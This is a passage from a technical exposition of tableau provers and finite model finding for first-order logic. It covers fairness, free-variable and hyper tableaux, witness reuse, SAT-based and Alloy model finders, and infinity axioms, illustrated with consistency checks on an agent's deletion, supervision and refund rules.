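Suppose a tableau never closes. If it has a finite open branch on which nothing remains to be done, the formulas on that branch form a Hintikka set. Otherwise the tableau grows forever. By König's lemma, an infinite tree has an infinite branch if every node has finitely many children. A tableau node has at most two, so the tableau has an infinite branch, which never closes.

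The infinite branch meets condition 1 because it never closes, but the proof needs fairness to guarantee the other four. Without it, a prover could work forever on some formulas and ignore the rest. A fair search uses every conjunctive, disjunctive and existential formula at some point, and applies every universal formula to every constant that ever appears, so conditions 2 to 5 hold. The infinite branch is then a Hintikka set, so it has a model, possibly an infinite one. If the original formulas have no model, a fair search can't produce such a branch, so the tableau closes after finitely many steps.

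Since the domain consists of constants, every satisfiable set of rules has a model that is finite or countably infinite. Function symbols change the proof only in that the prover must eventually apply each universal formula to every term it can build from the constants and function symbols, such as a, owner(a) and owner(owner(a)).

### Fairness to formulas

One additional rule can prevent an unfair prover from finding the conflict in the deletion policy. Suppose the engineer adds S1, the rule from the supervision policy that every agent has a supervisor. S1's formula has no condition limiting it to agents, so it applies to everything in the domain, including requests. As before, the prover uses the name a for the request on hold. If it then applies S1 before any other rule whenever it can, it introduces a supervisor c₁ for a, then c₂ for c₁, then c₃ for c₂, and continues forever. Each step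 is correct, but the prover never applies D1 or D2, which together would close the tableau in a few more steps.

The infinite branch describes a structure in which a is a request on hold and has an endless chain of supervisors. But nothing in that structure deletes the record for a, so D1 is false and the structure is not a model. An engineer would be wrong to take the long search as a sign that the rules are compatible.

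A queue prevents this. Cuconato's procedure gives each branch a list of outstanding jobs. A conjunctive, disjunctive or existential formula creates one job. A universal formula creates one job for each constant on the branch, and another whenever a new constant appears. The prover always takes the oldest job and puts new ones at the back. The version below also keeps the branches themselves in a queue:

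```
CHECK(formulas)
  start a branch with the formulas and the jobs they create
  put this branch in the queue of branches
  while the queue of branches is not empty:
    take the first branch B
    if B contains a formula and its negation:
      discard B
    else if B has no jobs and no constants:
      add a reserved constant to B, and the jobs it creates
      put B at the back of the queue of branches
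    else if B has no jobs:
      return "satisfiable" and the model that B describes
    else:
      take B's oldest job and apply the rule
      for each resulting branch C (one or two):
        put the jobs from new formulas and constants at the back of C's jobs
        put C at the back of the queue of branches
  return "unsatisfiable"
```

Only finitely many jobs are ahead of a new job when it joins the queue, and later jobs go behind it, so its turn always comes. With S1 in the set, the prover may therefore reach the contradiction later, but it will still reach it. If S1 comes before D1 and D2 whenever all three have new jobs, the thirteenth job on the surviving branch introduces the deletion b, which took five rule applications by hand. By the thirteenth job, S1 has produced only one supervisor, and its next one is still waiting in the queue.

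Because a plain queue spends much of its time on irrelevant instances, practical provers use priorities. For cases where a contradiction should appear soon, Cuconato mentions a strategy that handles conjunctive and existential formulas first, then universal ones, then disjunctive ones. He describes this as a special case of a fair strategy, but if the prover applies the priorities strictly, it is fair only when the prover eventually runs out of instances of universal formulas to add. With S1 there is always another instance, so the prover would never split the conditional on line 6 and never find the contradiction. Putting universal formulas last solves the problem, as long as the prover rotates among them. *A Strategy Language for Controlled Proof Search* (2026) offers another solution, with operators that interleave several search strategies so that an endless one can't hold up the others.

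### Fairness between branches

A search can treat every formula fairly and still neglect a branch. This can happen for the deletion policy without the hold, which has the two-object model described above. When the prover applies D1 to the deletion b, the tableau splits. On one branch, b is not a request, and this branch leads to the model. On the other, some deletion operates on the record for b. This makes no sense because b is an action, but the formulas don't rule it out.

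A depth-first prover finishes one branch before it turns to the next. If it takes the second branch first, it introduces a deletion c for b. It then applies D1 to c, takes the corresponding branch and introduces a deletion d for c. Even if the prover eventually processes every formula on this branch, the branch never closes or ends. By the completeness argument, it then describes an infinite model, which the prover can never finish writing down. The prover therefore never reaches the other branch, where it would find the two-object model.

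This kind of unfairness harms only the search for models. It cannot stop the prover from finding a contradiction as long as the search is fair to the formulas on each branch. If the rules have no model, every branch closes after finitely many steps, so a depth-first prover finishes each one and moves on to the next. Depth-first search is popular because it keeps only one branch in detail at a time, whereas the queue of branches in the pseudocode may have to hold an enormous number.

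*Coinductive Techniques for Checking Satisfiability of Generalized Nested Conditions* (Stoltenow, König and colleagues, 2024) presents a search algorithm that is fair in both respects. It works on graph conditions that are as expressive as first-order logic, and it must eventually extend every open branch. In the simpler of the paper's two settings, the algorithm reports "unsatisfiable" if there is no model, returns a finite model if one exists, and runs forever only if all models are infinite. The ordinary tableau rules don't guarantee this even with a fair choice of branches, because they never use an existing object as a witness for an existential formula.

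### Postponing the choice of instance

D2 has two universal quantifiers, so it has 100 instances on a branch with ten constants, and a queue eventually works through all of them. Free-variable tableaux avoid most of this work. When the prover applies a universal formula, it replaces the quantified variable with a placeholder such as X and determines later what X stands for.

The prover makes this decision by unification, which finds values for placeholders that make two expressions identical. For example, ¬Request(X) contradicts Request(a) if X = a. There may be many solutions, but a most general one covers all the others, and the prover can compute it in time proportional to the size of the expressions, as Hähnle notes.

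The object described by an existential formula may depend on a placeholder whose value is still open, so the prover uses a new function symbol, called a Skolem function, instead of a fresh constant. If D1 gives "if X is a request, some deletion operates on its record", the prover names this deletion f(X). Once X is set to a, the name becomes f(a), which replaces the earlier b. Applying D2 to two further placeholders, Y and Z, gives ¬Hold(Y), ¬For(Z, Y) and ¬Delete(Z) on separate branches. Unification sets Y to a and Z to f(a), and all the branches close without any guessing. *TableauxRocq* (2026) defines free-variable tableaux of this kind in the proof assistant Rocq.

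However, a placeholder can occur on several branches, and it must have the same value on all of them. *Goéland* (Cailler, 2025), a talk about the prover of that name, gives a simple example. Suppose that the company granted every request, but also that it did not grant request a or did not grant request b. The prover writes Granted(X) and then splits the disjunction. Setting X to a closes the branch with ¬Granted(a), but it also turns Granted(X) into Granted(a) on the other branch, which needs Granted(b) to close. The prover can easily fix this here by applying the universal formula again with a new placeholder and setting that one to b.

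A bad choice can also repeat itself forever. In Cailler (2023), in *Designing an Automated Concurrent Tableau-Based Theorem Prover for First-Order Logic*, there is an example that can be put in terms of refunds. The company granted a and did not grant b, and it grants each request exactly if it grants all of them:

Granted(a), ¬Granted(b), ∀x (Granted(x) ↔ ∀y Granted(y)).

This is contradictory, since granting a would require granting b. With X in place of x, the biconditional splits into a left branch containing Granted(X) and ∀y Granted(y), and a right branch containing ¬Granted(X) and ¬∀y Granted(y). If the prover starts on the left and sets X to b, that branch closes, but the right branch now contains ¬Granted(b), which contradicts nothing. The other formula there, ¬∀y Granted(y), only adds another ungranted request with a new name. If the prover applies the biconditional again and makes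 the same choice on the left, this repeats forever. Starting on the right works immediately, because setting X to a closes the right branch, and on the left ∀y Granted(y) contradicts ¬Granted(b).

The prover can also go wrong by closing a branch too soon. Cailler's example has the facts ¬P(a), ¬Q(b) and ¬R(c), and a rule that every x satisfies R(x) and at least one of P(x) and Q(x). Setting X to c closes both branches, because R(c) contradicts ¬R(c). But if R(X) appears only after several more steps, a prover that closes branches at the first opportunity sets X to a on the branch with P(X), or to b on the branch with Q(X). Either choice leaves the other branch open, and the prover can make the same mistake with each new copy of the rule.

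According to Cailler, choosing branches and formulas fairly is relatively easy. It is harder to decide whether to close a branch now or extend it, and which pair of literals to close it with. The earlier tableaux do not have this problem, because a step on one branch never alters another. Hähnle calls a tableau calculus destructive if a step can change what is already in the tableau, and reported in 1998 that nobody knew a practical destructive procedure that could always recover from its choices without backtracking. Twenty-five years later, Cailler still found no complete destructive procedure that closed branches one at a time without backtracking.

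### Backtracking, deepening and concurrent search

The safest approach is to postpone every closure until a single set of values closes all branches at once. The values chosen to close one branch then can't prevent another from closing, but the prover has to keep all the branches in memory and retest the whole tableau after every step. Breadth-first search through all possible tableaux is also complete, but it too runs out of memory quickly.

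Most free-variable provers have therefore combined backtracking with iterative deepening. The prover limits how often it may apply universal formulas on a branch. Within that limit, it tries one way of closing a branch, continues, and undoes the choice if the other branches can't close. If all choices fail, it raises the limit and starts again. Since only finitely many tableaux fit within each limit, the prover can't get stuck on a bad choice forever. Hähnle credits the idea to Stickel and notes that it takes only slightly longer than breadth-first search and uses far less memory. Baumgartner and colleagues object that such provers often backtrack excessively and rebuild whole tableaux.

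For consistency checks, this method is also better suited to confirming a suspected conflict than to showing that there is none. If the rules are compatible, the search fails at every limit, and the failure usually doesn't show whether a model exists or the limit was too low.

Cailler describes two provers that avoid undoing their choices. Princess records the values that could close each branch and closes the tableau when it finds a combination that works for all branches. When Zenon finds a value that would close a branch, it adds the corresponding instance to the branch and leaves the original formula, with its placeholder, unchanged.

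Goéland (Cailler, Rosain and colleagues, 2022) runs a separate process for every branch. Each process searches for values that close its branch and reports them to its parent, the process that started it. If the reported values agree, the parent closes that part of the tableau. Otherwise, the parent sends one of the proposals to all its children, which try again under that constraint. It keeps the other proposals in case this fails. In the refund example, the left process proposes b for X and the right one proposes a. The parent sends b first, but the right branch does not close, so the parent then sends a, which closes both branches.

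Goéland still backtracks over the proposals and uses iterative deepening to limit how often it reapplies a universal formula, but it avoids a fixed order in which one branch always imposes its choice on the others. The 2022 paper left the proof of fairness to future work, and Cailler's thesis proved completeness a year later. The version of Goéland in the thesis can also output proofs that the proof assistants Coq and Lambdapi can check, so trust in a reported contradiction need not depend on Goéland being free of errors.

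Cailler and colleagues compared Goéland with other provers on two groups of problems from TPTP, a standard library of test problems, with a limit of 300 seconds each:

| Prover | Method | Syntactic problems solved (of 263) | Set theory problems solved (of 464) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goéland | tableau | 199 | 150 |
| Goéland with rewriting | tableau | 199 | 278 |
| Zenon | tableau | 256 | 150 |
| Princess | tableau | 195 | 258 |
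| Leo-III | tableau | 195 | 177 |
| E | saturation | 261 | 363 |
| Vampire | saturation | 262 | 321 |

A saturation prover keeps deriving new formulas from the ones it has until it reaches a contradiction or has nothing left to derive. The two saturation provers tested beat every tableau prover on both groups of problems. Goéland improved most on set theory when it turned some axioms into rewrite rules, which directly replace an expression with its definition, so fair search was not its main limitation there. The problems are mathematical, so the provers might rank differently on agent rules.

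*Constraint Learning for Non-confluent Proof Search* (2026) acknowledges that tableau methods are no longer the state of the art for classical first-order proofs, but finds them still competitive when most of the axioms are irrelevant. A long policy in which only two or three rules conflict is such a problem. The provers that do well on these problems often use connection tableaux, in which each extension of a branch must contradict the last formula on it. This keeps the search close to the contradiction, but the search can fail if it starts in the wrong place. Hähnle gives the example of a set containing p, ¬p and an unrelated q. The set is contradictory, but a search that starts from q gets stuck because nothing in the set contradicts q. An engineer who doesn't know which rules conflict would have to let the prover try several starting points.

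### Hyper tableaux

Hyper tableaux take a different way round the problem of shared placeholders. They work on clauses, which have the form "if all of these atomic formulas hold, at least one of those does". The deletion policy with a request on hold becomes six clauses, again with f(x) as the name of the deletion for request x:

- Request(a)
- Hold(a)
- if Request(x), then Delete(f(x))
- if Request(x), then For(f(x), x)
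- if Hold(x) and For(y, x) and Delete(y), then contradiction
- Supervises(g(x), x)

The last clause is S1, with g(x) naming the supervisor of x. Apart from equality, the method needs only one rule. When a branch contains a match for every condition of a clause, the prover adds the conclusion, and if the conclusion has alternatives, it makes a branch for each. From Request(a) it obtains Delete(f(a)) and For(f(a), a). Together with Hold(a), these match all three conditions of the fifth clause, so the tableau closes. It never split, because no clause has alternatives, whereas the ordinary tableau had four leaves.

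S1 also causes no trouble here. Supervises(g(x), x) covers every x, so the prover doesn't have to produce supervisors one at a time, and no other clause has a condition about supervision. If the engineer adds S3, which passes supervision down the hierarchy, the prover can derive that g(g(x)) supervises x, then that g(g(g(x))) does, and so on without end, so it again needs a fair order in which to use the clauses.

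A variable on a branch of a hyper tableau always stands for every object, so one branch can't fix a variable's value on another. But the prover sometimes has to guess. If a clause says that everything is either granted or refused, with no condition to determine which object it is about, the prover must choose a specific term before it splits. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that this looks "obviously inefficient" compared with placeholders. They accept it because a choice on one branch never has to be undone because of another, and because it lets them use the efficient treatment of equality developed for saturation provers.

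## Finding finite models

S1, the rule that every agent has a supervisor, has a very small model, a company with one agent that supervises itself. The tableau rules described so far never find it. The existential rule always introduces a fresh constant, so even a fair search only extends the endless chain of supervisors from the previous section. With S1 alone, this chain is an infinite model, so the program runs forever without reporting a result.

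### Reusing witnesses

The prover can avoid the endless chain by trying the constants already on the branch. When a branch with constants c₁, …, cₙ contains ∃x A, the prover splits it into n + 1 branches. In each of the first n, it replaces x in A with a different existing constant, and in the last it uses a fresh one.

For S1, the prover starts with a reserved constant a, and the first existential step now gives two branches, one with Supervises(a, a) and one with Supervises(b, a). On the first branch, S1 has a witness for the only constant, so it is finished and describes the one-agent company. Whoever wrote the rule probably didn't want agents to supervise themselves, so the model also shows that S2 is missing.

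With S2 added, the branch containing Supervises(a, a) closes. On the other branch, b still needs a supervisor, and the prover tries a, b and a fresh c. S2 rules out b, but Supervises(a, b) causes no contradiction, so the prover finds a company of two agents that supervise each other. S3 excludes this model and every other finite one, as the next section proves.

The deletion policy has a similarly odd model. Suppose a customer asks for deletion and nothing is on hold. With witness reuse, the prover can satisfy D1 and D2 with a single object that is both a request and a deletion and operates on its own record. This is possible because the engineer never wrote down that requests are not actions. Small models often depend on omissions like this, so they are worth reading even when the engineer expected the policy to be satisfiable.

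### Why the search finds a finite model if there is one

Suppose the rules contain no function symbols and have a model M with n objects. We can follow a path down from the top of the tableau, always choosing a branch whose formulas are all true in M. At a disjunction, at least one side is true in M, so we take a true side. At an existential formula, M contains a witness. If a constant on the branch already names the witness, we take the branch that reuses that constant. Otherwise, we take the branch with the fresh constant and let it name the witness.

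This path never closes, because M can't make both a formula and its negation true. The path introduces at most n constants beyond those in the rules, since each fresh constant names an object that had no name before. Every formula on the path is part of an original rule, or the negation of such a part, with constants filled in. With finitely many constants there are finitely many such formulas, so the path ends. The finished path is a Hintikka set over a finite set of constants, so it has a finite model.

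The search still has to reach that branch, so it must be fair to branches as well as to formulas. De Nivelle and Meng note in *Geometric Resolution* that even with witness reuse, a depth-first prover can follow an infinite branch forever. The previous section's pseudocode already has a queue of branches, so the only change needed is for an existential job to produce n + 1 branches. The search then stops whenever the rules are contradictory or have a finite model, and runs forever only when they have infinite models and no finite ones.

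Burgess proposed tableau rules of this kind, and Boolos proved in *Trees and finite satisfiability* (1984) that they produce a finite open branch whenever a finite model exists. Bergmann extended the result to formulas with equality and function symbols in *Finite Tree Property for First-Order Logic with Identity and Functions* (2005).

Database researchers needed the same guarantee because a stored database is finite, so its rules and constraints must have a finite model. Bry and Manthey, in *Proving Finite Satisfiability of Deductive Databases*, kept Skolem functions as names for witnesses and looked for ways to identify a new name with an older one. In their example, every human has an ancestor, nobody is their own ancestor, and a is a human. The ancestor of a is f(a), whose ancestor is f(f(a)). Identifying f(a) with a fails because a would then be its own ancestor. Identifying f(f(a))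 with a works and gives two people who are each other's ancestors, like the two supervisors. Bry and Torge (1998), in *A deduction method complete for refutation and finite satisfiability*, dropped the Skolem functions and built the choice of witness into the treatment of existential quantifiers.

### What reuse costs

Suppose a branch has one constant and the prover has to process several existential formulas. The first formula produces two branches, one with a single constant and one with two. The second splits the one-constant branch into two and the two-constant branch into three, for a total of five. The third raises the total to 15.

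Each branch determines which of the k + 1 objects (the original and the k witnesses) are the same, so there is one branch for each way to partition the objects into groups. That gives 203 branches for k = 5 and 678,570 for k = 10. The ordinary existential rule would produce just one branch in either case. These totals count branches before any of them close, so an early contradiction can make the actual search much smaller.

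If the rules conflict, the extra branches are redundant. The fresh constant stands for an arbitrary witness, so closing its branch shows that no witness would work, but the prover still has to close the others. Witness reuse increases the closed tableau for the deletion policy from four leaves to seven, because the prover must also refute the possibility that request a is its own deletion. Bry and Manthey warn of a "severe overhead" on unsatisfiable formulas with any method of detecting finite models.

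De Nivelle and Meng reduce the repetition by learning lemmas. Their example, adapted to agents, has five rules. Four each require some agent to have one ability: reading customer data, sending email, browsing the web, or issuing refunds. The fifth is a security rule that forbids the company's agents to have all four abilities between them. Without lemmas, the prover would try all 15 ways of assigning the abilities to the same or different agents.

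With lemmas, the prover first gives all four abilities to one agent, which breaks the security rule. This contradiction doesn't depend on which agent issues refunds. Some agent must issue them, so the prover derives the lemma that no company can have the first three abilities. The same agent has those three, which contradicts the lemma, and the prover combines the lemma with the rule about browsing to derive that no company can have the first two. Two more steps complete the refutation, which never introduces a second agent.

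Sometimes a lemma applies only if the witness differs from certain objects. The prover must then try those objects as well as the fresh one, but it can skip the rest. De Nivelle and Meng report a much larger gain from another refinement, which uses the fact that some relations give each object only one witness. This refinement made the prover about a hundred times faster, especially on harder problems.

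### Search by domain size

Many model finders fix the size of the domain in advance instead of adding objects one at a time. To look for a model with n objects, the program numbers them from 1 to n and removes the quantifiers. ∀x A becomes the conjunction of A for 1, A for 2 and so on up to n, and ∃x A becomes the corresponding disjunction. Each remaining atomic formula, such as Supervises(2, 1), can be true or false. A SAT solver can then search for truth values that satisfy the whole formula. If there is no solution, the program increases n by one and tries again.

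For S1 and S2, take n = 1 first. S1 becomes Supervises(1, 1) and S2 becomes ¬Supervises(1, 1), so there is no solution. With n = 2, the formulas are:

```
S1 for object 1:   Supervises(1,1) ∨ Supervises(2,1)
S1 for object 2:   Supervises(1,2) ∨ Supervises(2,2)
S2 for object 1:   ¬Supervises(1,1)
S2 for object 2:   ¬Supervises(2,2)
```

S2 makes one disjunct false in each of the first two lines, so Supervises(2, 1) and Supervises(1, 2) must both be true. The resulting assignment is the only one of the 16 possible truth assignments to the four statements that works, and it is the same two-agent cycle that witness reuse produced.

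The size of the translation is easy to predict. A relation with k places needs nᵏ propositional variables, one for each way of filling the places. A clause with v universally quantified variables has nᵛ instances. The supervision policy grows like this:

| Objects | Variables for Supervises | Clauses from S1 | Clauses from S2 | Clauses from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
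| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 125,000 |

Each clause from S1 also gets longer, since it lists every object that might be the supervisor. S3 produces the most clauses because it has three universal quantifiers.

To handle functions, the program replaces each one, such as owner(y), with a relation, Owner(y, x), and adds a clause for every y requiring at least one of the n objects to be its owner. It also unpacks nested terms, so Hold(owner(y)) becomes "if Owner(y, x), then Hold(x)". *Computing Finite Models by Reduction to Function-Free Clause Logic* (Baumgartner, Fuchs and colleagues, 2007) proves that this translation works without an axiom limiting y to one owner. If a solution gives y several owners, one can keep any one of them and delete the others, because Owner occurs only in conditions, apart from the clauses that guarantee an owner. Baumgartner, Fuchs and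 colleagues still add the axiom by default because it usually makes the search slightly faster.

A program can also shorten the translation by splitting clauses. Suppose the clause is "P(x, y) or Q(y, z)" for all x, y and z. Its two parts share only y, so the program can introduce a new relation S and replace the clause with "P(x, y) or S(y)" and "if S(y), then Q(y, z)". With ten objects, this reduces the number of instances from 1,000 to 200.

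### Symmetry and memory

The numbers on the objects have no meaning, so every model has copies that differ only in the numbering. A naive search may repeatedly reject the same arrangement under different numbers. Symmetry breaking adds constraints that remove many of these copies while keeping at least one version of each model.

For example, if the rules name three agents and the domain has three objects, there are 27 ways to assign an object to each name. The program can require the first name to denote object 1 and the second to denote object 1 or 2, leaving the third free. Only six assignments remain, and any of the original 27 can be turned into one of them by renumbering the objects. Two of the six are still equivalent, because there are only five ways to partition three names. In Baumgartner and colleagues' experiments, this restriction alone let their program solve at least 40 more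 problems.

The method works better if the program can separate objects into kinds. If no formula compares a customer with a record or puts one in the other's place, the program can number the two kinds separately and break the symmetry within each. Baumgartner and colleagues infer the kinds automatically from the positions in which terms occur. They found more than one kind in over 60% of the satisfiable problems in the TPTP library, and using these kinds roughly doubled the speed.

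Paradox, a model finder from 2003, combines these techniques with a SAT solver. Researchers call this approach MACE-style, after an earlier program. Mace4, despite its name, searches directly for the values of the relations and functions instead of translating the problem for a SAT solver. A third approach, by Baumgartner and colleagues, keeps the universal quantifiers. For each size n, it replaces functions with relations, adds constants for the n objects, and gives the resulting clauses to Darwin, a prover that always reaches an answer on clauses whose only function symbols are constants. Darwin creates instances of the clauses only as it needs them.

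The difference matters most for relations with many places. Baumgartner and colleagues wrote a series of problems in which an n-place relation forces n constants to denote different objects. At n = 7, the relation alone requires 7⁷ = 823,543 propositional variables. Paradox solved this problem in 12 seconds and Mace4 in 178, but both failed at n = 8 and above. Baumgartner and colleagues' program reached n = 10, which it solved in 566 seconds, and never used more than about one megabyte of memory.

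The advantage disappeared on ordinary problems. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, Paradox solved 1,083 of 1,251 satisfiable TPTP problems, the Darwin version solved 1,074 and Mace4 solved 802. Paradox and the Darwin version each solved some problems that the other didn't. Agent rules mostly use relations with two or three places, so the number of objects and quantifiers is likely to be a bigger problem than the number of places.

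### Alloy and other bounded model finders

Engineers who write specifications often use Alloy, which combines a search of this kind with a language for describing objects and relations. A signature declares a set of objects and the relations they have, and a fact is a formula that must be true. The first two supervision rules look like this:

```
sig Agent { supervises: set Agent }
fact S1 { all x: Agent | some y: Agent | x in y.supervises }
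fact S2 { all x: Agent | x not in x.supervises }
run { some Agent } for 4
```

The last line is a command to find a model with at least one agent and at most four. Without "some Agent", a company with no agents would satisfy both facts, because Alloy allows a signature to be empty. The analyser translates the facts for a SAT solver and can list further models after the first. If requests and actions had separate signatures, they would have no objects in common, so the request that was its own deletion could not occur.

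*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes in Alloy what makes a computer network valid, adds requirements such as "the web application needs a login service", and has the analyser generate a list of models, which serve as networks for security training. An engineer could list the models of an agent's rules in the same way, to look at several permitted situations instead of only the first.

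A single bound on the number of objects is often wasteful, so some tools use a separate bound for each kind. *Bounded Structural Model Finding with Symbolic Data Constraints* (Boronat, 2026) describes such a model finder for Maude, a language for specifying and analysing systems. Its example has one company, exactly two employees and up to two projects. The chief executive has no manager, nobody manages themselves directly or through others, and every manager has a higher rank than the people they manage. The program first creates the objects and then tries links between them, while an SMT solver checks the ranks. The program abandons a partial model as soon as the model contains an error that no further link could repair.

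The example avoids the problem with S1 by exempting the chief executive, but nothing requires the other employee to have a manager. Boronat shows how to check for this by searching for a model in which an employee other than the chief executive has no manager. Such a model is a counterexample to the claim that everyone below the chief executive has a manager.

### Recent competition results

The CADE ATP System Competition (CASC) compares automatic provers every year. On 27 July 2026, it brought back a division for first-order formulas that have a model, including claims that a counterexample refutes (Sutcliffe, *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, 2026). Eight systems ran in it, among them the provers Vampire and iProver, a 2026 version of Mace4 and a new program called FMB4J. Vampire won this division and all the others, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World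 Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026).

A year earlier, the competition had a similar division for formulas whose variables have types. Vampire 5.0 solved 110 of the division's 150 problems, iProver 3.9.3 solved 86 and the SMT solver cvc5 solved 56, according to the scores published by TPTP. Vampire is mainly a saturation prover, but its developers credit its success on satisfiable problems largely to a built-in finite model builder.

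Some solved problems in these divisions have no finite model. Under the 2026 rules, a prover can either list a domain and the meaning of each symbol or submit a saturated set, in which it has drawn every conclusion its method requires without finding a contradiction. Such a set proves that a model exists even if all models are infinite, though an engineer would find it much harder to read than a list of objects. The organisers also leave out problems that almost every system solves or that none has solved, so the percentages don't predict how often a prover would succeed on a company's rules.

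In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, Janota (2025) ran Vampire on a large, complete collection of problems about whether one algebraic equation implies another. Vampire proved all the implications that hold and refuted the vast majority of those that don't.

### What a failed search shows

If a program reports no model up to size n, the rules have no model with n objects or fewer, but they may still have a larger finite model, or only infinite ones. For example, a rule that every refund needs approval from three different agents has no model with a refund and only two agents, but it isn't contradictory.

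The same caution applies when the engineer hopes to find nothing. Suppose a search finds no trace of up to five events in which private data leaks. A leak that takes six events is still possible, so the engineer must report the bound as part of the result, as Boronat does with "unsatisfiable within the declared bounds".

For rules without equality, testing size n is enough, because if no model of that size exists, no smaller one does either. Any smaller model can be enlarged by adding a copy of an object and giving the copy the same relations as the original. The two objects satisfy the same formulas without equality, so every such formula keeps its truth value. The two supervisors could become three in this way. The argument fails for rules with equality, which can require, for example, exactly one administrator.

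For some restricted languages, the search does not need to go beyond a certain model size, as a later section explains. For other languages, an engineer can run a prover alongside the model finder. The prover stops if the rules are contradictory, and the model finder stops if they have a finite model. If the rules have only infinite models, the model finder never succeeds and the prover finds no contradiction.

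### Incremental bounded checking

Bounding the number of objects works badly when rules mention dates or amounts. A year has 8,760 hours, so if every hour is an object, even a short trace needs a huge domain. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds the number of events and leaves the dates and amounts to an SMT solver. It represents each event as a relational object, a record with a time, data values and a flag for whether the event occurs.

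Their program starts with a small set D of events and gives the solver two problems. In the first, it creates a new event for every existential quantifier but applies universal rules only to events in D. This is an over-approximation, because the solver may accept traces in which the new events break the universal rules. If this weaker problem has no solution, the original rules have none, whatever the number of events.

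The second question adds the requirement that every new event be identical to one in D. This is an under-approximation, since it excludes any trace that needs more events than D contains. Any solution is real, though, because the rules hold for all the events in it. If the first question has a solution but the second doesn't, the program takes a smallest solution to the first, adds events from it to D, and tries again.

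For an example with agents in place of events, let D contain only agent a, and take S1 and S2 as the rules. In the over-approximation, a needs a supervisor b and must not supervise itself. Neither rule applies to b yet, so there is a solution. In the under-approximation, b has to be a, which S2 forbids, so there is no solution. The program then adds b to D. Now both agents need supervisors, and the under-approximation requires these to be a or b. The solver finds the two-agent cycle, in which a and b supervise each other. It chooses which witnesses to reuse within one query, whereas a tableau would make a branch for each.

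Feng and colleagues also keep the queries small by adding requirements only as they are needed. The program starts with only the violation it is looking for. When it finds a candidate trace, it checks the trace against the full list of requirements and adds one that the trace breaks. If every requirement were included from the start, grounding each one with k nested quantifiers over v events would produce on the order of vᵏ instances.

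One of their examples concerns a centre that stores health data. By law, nobody may access personal health information that is inaccurate or out of date. The centre has three requirements:

- Nobody may access data until 360 hours after its collection.
- An update must come more than 168 hours after the last collection or update.
- An accessed value must come from a collection or update in the past 168 hours.

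The first three requirements don't guarantee that the centre obeys the law. The waiting time applies to updates but not to collecting the same data again, so the centre can collect a new value and still use the old one. If a fourth requirement forbids collecting the same data twice, the legal rule follows from the four requirements.

A proof of unsatisfiability may need very few events. Suppose an access must occur within the first 359 hours. The first requirement then requires a collection at least 360 hours earlier, which is before the clock starts, so adding events cannot produce a solution. But if every event requires another with a larger value, the over-approximation always has a solution and the under-approximation never does. The program keeps adding events until it reaches its limit and reports "bounded-UNSAT", meaning that it found no solution within the bound but one may exist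 beyond it. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 24 properties in five case studies from healthcare, business administration, banking and aviation.

### Proving that a bad state is unreachable

Besides giving an example of permitted behaviour or of a violation, a finite model can prove that a violation never happens, even in a system with infinitely many possible states. In *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification*, Lisitsa (2010) represents the states of a system as terms and writes formulas that entail, for each state the system can reach, that this state is reachable. If the system could reach a bad state, the formulas would therefore entail "a bad state is reachable". A finite model that makes the formulas true and this statement false shows that they don't entail it, so the system can't reach a bad state.

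Suppose an agent keeps a ledger and records every refund as a pair of entries, one debit and one credit. The constant empty denotes the empty ledger, add(x) is ledger x with one more entry, and Reach(x) means that ledger x can occur. Two formulas describe the system:

Reach(empty)

∀x (Reach(x) → Reach(add(add(x)))).

The bad state is a ledger with a single entry, add(empty). A model finder therefore adds ¬Reach(add(empty)) and searches for a model. No model has only one object, because empty and add(empty) would then be the same. There is a model with two objects, in which empty denotes object 1, add maps 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, and Reach is true of 1 only. Applying add twice to 1 gives 1, so both formulas are true, and Reach is false of add(empty), which is object 2.

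One object represents ledgers with an even number of entries, and the other represents those with an odd number. The model proves that the agent cannot reach a ledger with one entry, or any other odd number, however many refunds it makes. A search through traces up to a fixed length could not prove this.

Lisitsa's main example is a row of processes that must not use a shared resource at the same time. Each process is green, black, blue or red, and only a red one may use the resource. The rules for changing colour depend on the other processes in the row. For instance, a blue process may turn red only if all those to its left are green. The property to verify is that no row of any length ever contains two red processes. Lisitsa treats a row as a term built from its colours and uses Mace4 to search for a model in which no reachable row contains two reds. The search took 0.03 seconds to find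 one. He also proves that, if the model finder is complete, the method can verify everything about such rows that two established methods for systems of unlimited size can.

The formulas must cover every state the system can reach, but they may also describe behaviour it doesn't have. Leaving out a restriction on what an agent can do may therefore make the proof fail, but can't make it wrong. The proof can be wrong if the formulas leave out something the agent can do. For example, if they omit that a tool sometimes writes a single entry after a failed refund, the two-object model still satisfies them, but the real ledger can contain an odd number of entries. Some safe systems have only infinite countermodels. For those, a finite model finder runs forever, as does a theorem prover that tries to derive the bad state.

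## Undecidability and rules that only infinite models satisfy

Under the supervision policy, every agent has a supervisor (S1), no agent supervises itself (S2), and whoever supervises a supervisor also supervises that supervisor's subordinates (S3). A search with witness reuse quickly finds finite models for S1 alone and for S1 with S2, but it never stops when given all three rules.

### A chain with no top

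Suppose a company with n agents satisfies all three rules. Take any agent a₀. By S1, some agent a₁ supervises a₀, some a₂ supervises a₁, and so on, which gives a list a₀, a₁, …, aₙ with n + 1 entries. The company has only n agents, so some agent appears twice, at positions i and j with i < j. By S3, an agent's supervisor is also supervised by everyone later in the list, and so is the agent itself, so aⱼ supervises aᵢ. Since aᵢ and aⱼ are the same agent, that agent supervises itself, which S2 forbids.

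An infinite company can satisfy the policy. Let the agents be the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and let y supervise x whenever y is greater than x. Every number has a greater one, no number is greater than itself, and a number greater than y is also greater than every number below y. The conjunction of the three rules is therefore an infinity axiom, a formula that is satisfiable but has no finite model.

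A tableau builds this infinite company one agent at a time. The listing below shows the start of a search with witness reuse, without the splits that S3's conditionals cause:

```
S1 for a    try a:      Supervises(a, a)    closed by S2
            fresh b:    Supervises(b, a)    open
S1 for b    try a:      Supervises(a, b)    S3 gives Supervises(a, a), closed by S2
            try b:      Supervises(b, b)    closed by S2
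            fresh c:    Supervises(c, b)    S3 gives Supervises(c, a), open
S1 for c    try a:      Supervises(a, c)    S3 gives Supervises(a, a), closed by S2
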